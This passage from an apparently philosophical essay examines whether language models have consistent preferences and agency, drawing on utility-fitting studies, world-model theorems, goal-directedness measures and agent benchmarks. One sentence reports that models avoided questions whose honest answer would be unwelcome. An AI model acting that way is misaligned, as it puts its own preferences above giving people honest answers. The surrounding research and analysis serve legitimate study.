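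The ten-to-one ratio makes the preference sound stronger than it may be. To calculate it, they assumed that saving N lives in country X has utility

U(N) = a·ln N + b,

where a measures how much the number of lives matters and b depends on the country. If a is the same for two countries, the numbers of lives that count as equally good are in the ratio

N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a).

As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.1 and the countries differ in b by 0.23, which gives a ratio of e^2.3, or about 10. If each outcome's utility has a variance of 1, a model offered equal numbers of lives would still pick the favoured country only about 56 per cent of the time. A slight preference for one country can therefore produce a large ratio if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. The ratio alone doesn't show whether nationality affects those choices a lot or the number of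 lives affects them very little.

On the behavioural reading of preferences, there may be no fact about which scale shows what GPT-4o really prefers, since its answers on both scales are choices. If we forced Tom to pick a career, he might pick a different one next time. A model's forced choice may also change, but with a model we can at least check this by asking again in another form.

### One ordering or several?

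In June 2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent in every area. This suggests that, within each area, a single ranking summarizes each model's choices well.

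A few months later, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached a different conclusion about seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave each model lists of 50 items and asked it to compare every pair, in both orders and with four wordings. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in an accident with a runaway car, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of atoms.

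Their test depends on how a single ordering with random noise should behave. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If one ordering lies behind its choices and the noise is of the usual kind, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A is further from C than either is from B. In symbols, if P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are at least one half, then

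P(A ≻ C) ≥ max( P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) ).

In nearly every case, the models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain. They still broke it when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, one of OpenAI's open models, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

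Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several orderings, each of which is consistent. Voting theorists have known for centuries that orderings can produce a cycle when we combine them. Suppose a model follows each of these orderings a third of the time:

| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose a model chooses at random among three equally likely orderings: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though none of the orderings is circular. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures like this to the choices and found that they often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. In the runaway car scenario, the best fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of nearly five equally common orderings, while Gemma 4 31B had one.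 Data from human volunteers gave between two and three.

This result need not conflict with the 94.4 per cent figure, because a single ranking can correctly predict which option a model will usually pick while getting the probabilities wrong. Chawla and colleagues tested the probabilities. The two studies also used different models and items.

The same analysis also found several orderings in some models' answers about facts, so the separate orderings may not be different sets of values inside one model. The analysis needed almost five orderings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of cities, which have only one correct order. Those orderings presumably don't reflect different values. The model may just be guessing, and using different clues for different pairs. The orderings for jokes and accidents could have a similar source, and Chawla and colleagues say only that the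 models behave as if they had several orderings.

If each conversation counts as a separate subject, as Beckmann and Butlin's view of virtual instances implies, every subject could have a consistent ordering even though the network's combined answers are circular. We could test this by asking the model for many comparisons within one conversation. If its answers all follow one of the fitted orderings, the inconsistency is between conversations.

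*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out two standards for whether a model ranks seven moral principles in a single order. For each pair of principles, the model repeatedly chooses which is worse to violate. Under the weaker standard, its more frequent choice for every pair must fit one overall order. Under the stricter standard, at least nine in ten of its choices for each pair must fit that order. The 21 pairs allow about 2.1 million patterns of majority choices, and only 5,040 of them fit an order. A model that chose at random would therefore have about a 1 in 416 chance of meeting even the weaker standard.

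### Do models choose what they say they prefer?

Models in these experiments usually choose between descriptions, and their choices have no further effect. Ruth may sincerely say she prefers swimming to running and then never go to the pool, so it is worth comparing what models say with what they do.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding. Tagliabue and Dung then let each model move around a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the free condition, it could go anywhere. In the cost condition, entering the favourite-topics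 room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost only 2. In the reward condition, entering the favourite-topics room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20.

The models read these average numbers of letters per session:

| Model | Condition | Favourite topics | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4 | Cost | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4 | Reward | 3.6 | 3.3 |
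| Sonnet 4 | Free | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Cost | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4 | Reward | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Cost | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Reward | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 roughly followed its stated preferences, even when this cost it coins. Sonnet 4 did so when free to choose but mostly went for the coins when the criticism room paid well. Sonnet 3.7, the oldest model, showed no clear favourite in the free condition, where its chosen topics made up only 26 per cent of the letters it read.

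Sonnet 4's change of behaviour isn't inconsistent, since it may value coins more than conversation about consciousness. But nobody had told the models what the coins were for, and the models handled them badly. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left, and Sonnet 4 didn't grasp that it could stay in a room and keep reading after paying once. It is hard to tell how a model weighs a topic against money if it doesn't understand what it is paying.

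Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being and made changes that should not have affected the answers, such as requiring the model to put a flower symbol after every word. The changes generally altered the models' answers, though some patterns remained. The researchers are uncertain whether they measured the models' welfare, and say their results are not strong evidence of preferences in any demanding sense.

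A larger study, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), followed in August 2026. It tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Each model chose between two tasks and then started on the one it chose. In one experiment, the options were a certain amount of a task or twice as much. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

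Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the task it chooses gives a model a reason to choose as it really prefers. This works for people because someone who picks the tedious task has to endure it. It is unclear whether anything comparable is true of a model. Still, the model's choice of task affects what it does next, unlike the choice between a kayak and a horse.

Other attempts to connect rankings with behaviour have been less successful. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to seven models, used the resulting rankings in behavioural experiments, and found that the preferences did not act as incentives. Wang and colleagues also report that Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared stated with revealed preferences and found only moderate consistency within models.

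### When can we read preferences off a system's choices?

A model can also seem inconsistent because it has misunderstood its options. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) work out mathematically what an observer can still learn in that case. They assume an assistant receives a menu S, interprets it as a possibly different menu I(S), and picks the option in I(S) that it ranks highest. The observer sees S and the choice, but not I(S).

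Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for a vegetarian lunch and it suggests fish soup. She then asks for any lunch at all and it suggests spaghetti carbonara. It has clearly misunderstood "vegetarian", but we can still learn something about its preferences if it meets one condition:

if S is part of T, then I(S) is part of I(T).

Whatever the assistant counts as a vegetarian lunch, it must also count as a lunch. It counted fish soup as a vegetarian lunch, so it must have considered the soup when it chose the carbonara for lunch, and it must prefer the carbonara. In general, if it picks y from one menu and x from a larger menu that contains the first, it prefers x to y. If these preferences never form a cycle, some ordering of the options and some way of misreading menus together explain all its choices.

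Many orderings may fit the same recommendations, however. If the assistant never suggests salad, we can't tell whether it ranks salad below the soup or has failed to recognize salad as a lunch option. An assistant could therefore make every recommendation Ruth would have made and still have different preferences.

To identify the whole ordering, Kops and Tsakas also need the assistant to treat one menu as part of another only when it is. They prove that its misunderstandings then amount to a consistent swapping of labels, such as always reading "soup" as "salad" and "salad" as "soup". An observer can discover the swap by offering each dish alone and seeing what the assistant picks. If the assistant reads every menu correctly, its choices obey the weak axiom and reveal its ordering in the ordinary way.

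This result is more hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann's because Kops and Tsakas allow only one kind of mistake. They assume that the assistant always picks what it ranks highest among the options it thinks it has, and that it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same menu. GPT-4o did not give the same answer when the car and the money changed places. We would first need to find out whether the model misreads the options, is indifferent between them, or favours the letter A.

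### A stable ordering, an ability or a learned pattern?

Mazeika and colleagues reject the view that language models only repeat patterns in the text they learned from, because the preferences they found fit together so well. But a model could have learned an ordering from text, since people who write about money, illness and poverty mostly agree about which outcomes are better. The utilities of more capable models also resemble one another more closely, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data is the reason.

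Training text may also explain some of the preferences that Wang and colleagues call emergent, meaning that training goals do not easily account for them. People often complain about tedious work, and a model trained on their complaints may make the choices they would. The models' favourite questions were built by researchers from what models write without direction. A preference for these questions may be little more than a tendency to produce the text that comes most readily.

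Learning a preference from others does not make it less real. Ruth learned many of hers from her parents, and they still guide what she does. A model's preferences could be just as real if they stayed the same when someone rephrased the question and if they affected the model's actions. Further training can change a model's preferences, just as experience changes people's. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

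For large models and very different outcomes, the evidence supports a fairly stable preference ordering, at least on the behavioural reading. The ordering persists across translation, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated text, and it rarely contains cycles. For similar outcomes, the evidence better supports an ability to produce a ranking when asked than a stable ordering. GPT-4o could rank countries, but didn't when it could answer "no preference". Gustafsson's calculator, by contrast, gives the same answer to a sum whenever we ask.

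Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences, such as how much she would pay for a particular flight, flat or hotel room. No single utility function came close to reproducing the numbers. Because the judgements were about somebody else, they aren't evidence of what the models themselves prefer. But they suggest that a model can compare two options sensibly without being able to put a whole set of them on one scale.

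The link between how a model ranks options and how it acts is the least certain part. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers usually estimate a model's preferences within one task and don't check whether those preferences explain its behaviour in a strategically different one. Ruth's friends can predict which job she will take partly because they have seen what she gives up for her parents at weekends. Opus 4's willingness to pay for its favourite room is a small piece of evidence of the same kind, but Sonnet 3.7 hardly sought out the topics it had named as its favourites, even when they were free.

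## Does success at reaching goals show that a system can relate states of affairs?

Lune's first condition for a rational agent was the ability to see how one state of affairs relates to another. We can't observe this ability directly, but we can see whether a system reaches its goals. One success proves little, since a traveller may catch the last train by wandering into the station. But since 2024 researchers have proved that if a system succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, or copes with a wide enough range of changes, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. These theorems connect the two accounts of rational agency because they let us infer what information an agent has from how well it gets results.

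### Success at many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently without representing it. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good at achieving many multi-step goals must have a world model. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

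They assume an environment with a finite number of states. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability p. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, sees which state it is in, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

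The agent does not have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. The condition doesn't require the agent to have complete or transitive preferences. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer who knows only how such an agent would choose can calculate an estimate p̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

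|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate gets better as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals.

### How the proof works

Suppose a delivery vehicle moves only between a depot and a station. It can leave the depot by a short aisle or a long one. Parked trolleys sometimes block the short aisle, so the vehicle gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise returns to the depot. An examiner doesn't know this probability and wants to learn it from the vehicle's choices.

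She gives the vehicle a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It sets off by the short aisle, and then gets through at most k times in its next ten attempts at that aisle.
- It sets off by the long aisle, and then gets through the short aisle more than k times in ten attempts.

The first move is in effect a bet on how often the short aisle will be clear. After that, the vehicle can only keep returning to the depot and trying again. The examiner repeats the question with different values of k:

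| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Long aisle |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Long aisle |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Short aisle |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Short aisle |

The best possible vehicle switches to the short aisle when k reaches 7. The examiner subtracts 0.5 from 7, divides by the 10 attempts, and estimates p as 0.65. A vehicle with a failure rate of up to 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, because either bet would then keep it within that limit. Her estimate would range from 0.55 to 0.75.

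She can be more precise by asking about more attempts. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with two sub-goals for each attempt and one for the first move. For the vehicle with a failure rate of 0.5, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.2 with ten attempts and below 0.07 with a hundred. She can repeat this for every other action and state to build a model of the whole environment.

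The theorem applies even to very poor agents if their goals are deep enough. For an agent that might succeed only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent, the examiner would need goals about 17,000 sub-goals deep to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 for the short aisle.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For the least experienced, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, since an observer can't use deeper goals to recover information that an agent never acquired. The method worked fairly well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee didn't apply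 to them. However, these agents had explicit models and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, while the proof is what supports the claim that a successful agent must have such information, however its designers built it.

### What the theorem leaves out

A narrow agent may never face the kind of bet the proof uses. A vehicle that serves one station by one route can do its job perfectly without information about the other aisles. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a world model. To choose the aisle more likely to take it to the station on its next move, a vehicle needs to know only which aisle is better. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1, so we can't use its choice to bound either probability.

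A capable agent can be ignorant of rare events. Suppose an aisle floods once in a thousand trips. For a vehicle with a failure rate of 0.5 and goals of depth 21, the error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.014, which is fourteen times the true probability, so the vehicle could meet the standard without knowing that the aisle ever floods.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, although the estimates are worse because such an agent can mix two strategies without learning which is better. It also covers some environments that the agent can't fully observe. But if every state looked the same, the best choices might not depend on the probabilities, and then nobody could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. *World Models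 in Pieces* (2026) considers an agent that would do well if a certain model of its environment were true but does badly in the real environment. The agent's failure then shows that the model is wrong about at least one transition.

An agent can contain a model in the sense that its choices encode one, even if the agent never uses the model to predict anything. Suppose a programmer works out the right answer to each of the examiner's bets and stores the answers in a table, as in Block's machine. The examiner could recover the 0.7 from the table just as she did from the vehicle, but only the programmer ever used that information to predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that an agent's policy, the rule that determines its choices, encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with that model, and they make no claims about what the agent knows.

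*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) partly closes this gap. It proves that if an agent does well on average at a suitable range of bets about what its actions will lead to, its memory must distinguish between situations that call for clearly different predictions. This doesn't show that the agent deliberates. But a system that handles a vast range of goals with limited memory can't have a separate entry for each, so it must have some more general method. We can reasonably take broad success as evidence that the system uses its information, provided we can rule out that somebody prepared the answers.

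The theorem establishes more than Savage's. If an agent's choices satisfy his axioms, we can describe it as acting on certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the actual probabilities, because an agent that got them badly wrong would not succeed often enough.

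### Success when the environment changes

Knowing what usually happens is different from knowing what causes it. Suppose patients who take a certain drug often have a bad reaction. The drug may cause the reactions, or doctors may give it mainly to patients who are already likely to have one. A program could predict reactions well in either case until the hospital began giving the drug to everyone.

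Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that adapts well to enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what. They measure success by regret, the difference between the expected utility of the agent's choices and that of the best possible choices. In their setting, the agent is told what has changed and has to choose well without further training.

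We can illustrate their proof with a program on Ruth's ward that decides whether to call a doctor. It scores 1 if it calls for a patient who is having a reaction or stays silent for one who isn't, and 0 otherwise. The examiner tells it that a share q of patients will get the drug and that the rest are certain to have a reaction. The program must decide before it learns anything about a particular patient. If r is the chance that the drug leads to a reaction, a patient's overall chance of having one is

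rq + (1 − q).

The program should call if this probability is more than a half and stay silent if it is less. The examiner raises q from 0 and notes where the program stops calling. If it stops at q = 0.625, then r, the chance of a reaction with the drug, must be 0.2. She then repeats the test with the first group certain not to get the drug. If the program now stops calling at about q = 0.526, the chance of a reaction without the drug is 0.05. The drug therefore raises the chance of a reaction by 15 percentage points, and anyone could learn this just by watching when the program calls.

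If the agent always chooses perfectly, the examiner can recover the causes of everything that affects its utility, and their probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in her estimates grow roughly in proportion to that regret, and she may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any of these changes.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant feature of the environment, and with mixtures of those changes. The examiner has to know the agent's utility function. The best decision must depend on what the environment is like, and the proof does not cover a few finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt also consider only decisions that don't alter the facts they depend on, such as calling a doctor, which doesn't affect whether the patient is already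 having a reaction. They expect the result to hold for decisions that do alter those facts, such as those of a delivery vehicle that changes its situation every time it moves, but they did not prove it.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to achieve new goals in a familiar one. If two features of an environment always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this once something else interferes with one of them. A capacity account that requires an agent to relate states of affairs should therefore specify whether the agent must know only what its own actions lead to, or also what would happen if something else intervened.

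### Good predictions from a faulty map

These theorems apply only to agents that succeed widely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) shows that success at a narrower task can be misleading. The paper tests models like those behind chatbots, but trained on sequences such as the turns of taxi rides or the moves of the board game Othello. A model that had learned how the streets connect would treat two routes to the same corner alike, because the same onward journeys are possible from both. It would also distinguish routes to different corners, because some onward journey must be possible from one and not the other.

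A model trained on random journeys treated equivalent routes alike 100 per cent of the time when the test looked only one turn ahead, but it scored 50 per cent on the full test, which also looked further ahead. Checking only that each next turn was legal would have given no reason to doubt the model's map.

The Othello results show that training can determine whether a model handles unusual positions. The researchers compared a model trained on artificially generated games with one trained on championship games. They sometimes replaced a model's predicted move with another legal move and let it continue. The model trained on artificial games still played near-perfect games, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Presumably it had learned what good players tend to do next rather than what the rules allow from an unusual position.

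This is consistent with the work of Richens and colleagues. A model that predicts only the next turn resembles their agent that looks one step ahead, and a model that fails after a detour does not achieve a wide range of goals. Hospital delivery system A had the same weakness, since it did well only in familiar layouts. But a tester who samples only ordinary cases can easily overestimate how widely a system succeeds.

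Other evidence suggests that a network can use its representation of the world. Richens and Everitt describe a study by Li and colleagues (2022), who found a representation of the board inside a network that had learned to predict legal Othello moves. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even if the new position could not have occurred in the training games. To establish this, they had to change the representation and observe the effect, not just count legal moves.

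### Three ways to measure goal-directedness

An agent may know how the world works and still make little use of that knowledge, so we need separate evidence that its behaviour is directed at an outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes a causal approach, defining agents as, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose engineers rebuild a factory so that the short aisle leads to the wrong station. A vehicle that switches to the long aisle because of this change passes the test, while one that keeps following its old route fails.

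To test whether a system itself can adapt to a change, and not just its designer or its training process, we should make the change after the system has been built or trained, and give the system information about it. If we reverse a thermostat's wiring so that "on" cools the room, the thermostat will make a cold room colder, although its designer would have built it differently if she had known about the reversal. Likewise, a trained network may not respond to a change made today, although it would have learned a different policy if the change had come before its training.

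*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this work but replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a scale. It asks how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a vehicle chooses between two aisles every day and takes the one that gets its parts there sooner on nine days out of ten. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of 0.5. If we assume that the vehicle wants to be quick but is somewhat unreliable, we can give the quicker aisle a probability of 0.9. The average improvement, measured in bits, is

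0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

A vehicle that chose between the two aisles at random would score 0, and one that always took the quicker aisle would score 1. With eight aisles, the highest possible score would be 3.

The candidate goals have to be about outcomes, such as when the parts arrive. If we could also include "doing exactly what the vehicle did", every system would get a perfect score, which is the problem we met with the falling stone. The predictive measure has two advantages over the method of Kenton and colleagues: we don't have to decide beforehand which features of a situation represent the agent's utility, and the result doesn't depend on whether we add variables for how each part of the system works. With their method, we can find an agent in a causal model that includes these variables and none in essentially the same model without them. But the predictive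 measure depends only on the system's choices, so a table of ready-made answers could score as highly as an agent that plans.

Neither measure distinguishes a system that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to make this distinction by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They broke a task into subtasks, tested the model on each, used the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with how well it actually did.

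For example, suppose a model has to find the heaviest of three parcels with an unreliable set of scales. When someone asks it only to weigh one parcel as accurately as it can, it takes ten readings and averages them. From this we calculate that it could find the heaviest parcel 90 per cent of the time. In the full task it takes only two readings of each parcel and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would succeed 33 per cent of the time, so the model has achieved

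(70 − 33) / (90 − 33) ≈ 0.65

of the improvement over guessing that its abilities allow. These figures are invented, but Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. Their tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans.

This measure comes closest to capturing the difference between having an ability and using it. But combining the parts of a task may itself be an ability. A model that can weigh parcels and compare numbers might not be able to plan how many readings to take, and its low score would then be due to poor planning, not a lack of effort. If the model did much better when someone reminded it to take more readings, we would have some reason to think it already had the ability and wasn't using it.

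### Looking for beliefs and goals inside

Researchers have also begun to compare what a model does with what goes on inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of an agent that must reach a target on a grid with obstacles. The researchers look in the agent's network for information about the grid and for plans several moves long, then check whether its moves make sense given that information. A wrong turn may be sensible if the agent's information puts a wall in the wrong place. This could help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by sometimes letting us tell a mistaken belief from an unusual preference.

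*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) does something similar for the goals of language models that write programs in several steps. It looks for a representation of the next sub-goal that is distinct from the model's prediction of the next word. Without that distinction, evidence of a "goal" might show only that the model was about to write certain words.

Beliefs and goals would be much easier to find in a system whose designers had put them in labelled places. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of agency based on systems of this kind. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. On their definition, an agent's actions must be based on its own beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and be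 explainable in terms of those states.

They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze in which one arm has cheese and the other gives a shock. The agent can go left, go right or first visit a cue. To compare agents, they use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it expects to observe. If left and right each lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, choosing between them gives the agent no control over which it gets, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it knows the cheese is on the left, the same choice gives it 1 bit. Visiting the cue is therefore useful even though it has no cheese.

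This makes the relation between knowledge and control clear. But empowerment doesn't measure whether an agent uses its control sensibly, since someone who knew where the cheese was and went to the shock would have just as much empowerment. Wilson and colleagues also say that their agents are always rational given their model of the world, so any odd behaviour must come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model. If we described an ordinary agent this way, it could never fail to do what best satisfied its preferences. Ruth's signing with the cruise line would have to mean she had strange preferences or false beliefs, when she may just have chosen badly. The proposal works better as a design for agents whose reasons we can inspect than as a test for language models, whose beliefs and preferences aren't labelled.

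### Long tasks and unfamiliar environments

The best-known measurements of AI agents concern how much they can do without help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

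Long tasks usually require some planning, but a longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plans better. Suppose a task consists of 100 steps and any slip ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99.3 per cent of the time will finish about half the time. If its accuracy rises to 99.65 per cent, it will finish a 200-step task about as often, even if it looks no further ahead than before. METR also measures task length in hours of human work rather than sub-goals. A day of routine corrections might require less foresight than a ten-minute puzzle, so we can't put METR's figures into the formula of Richens and colleagues.

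ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether an agent can find out how states of affairs are related. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the agent has to discover what its actions do and what it should aim for. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best AI system scored below 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

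The two September scores come from different systems built around the same network, which suggests that some of the ability to keep track of an unfamiliar environment depends on the surrounding software. Both scores make it hard to maintain that such systems succeed only where they have seen the answers before. But a system can solve a puzzle by trying things until something works, and the score alone doesn't show how much it foresaw. Chai and Railton think language models can answer "What if?" questions to some extent, but that it remains open how far this can lead to genuine reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

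Once the system had solved the puzzle, an examiner could test it more strictly by giving it a new goal in the same environment, one that its previous moves would not achieve, and allowing it only one attempt. A system that had learned what each move does should often be able to work out a new sequence before making its first move, while one that had merely found a sequence that worked would probably fail.
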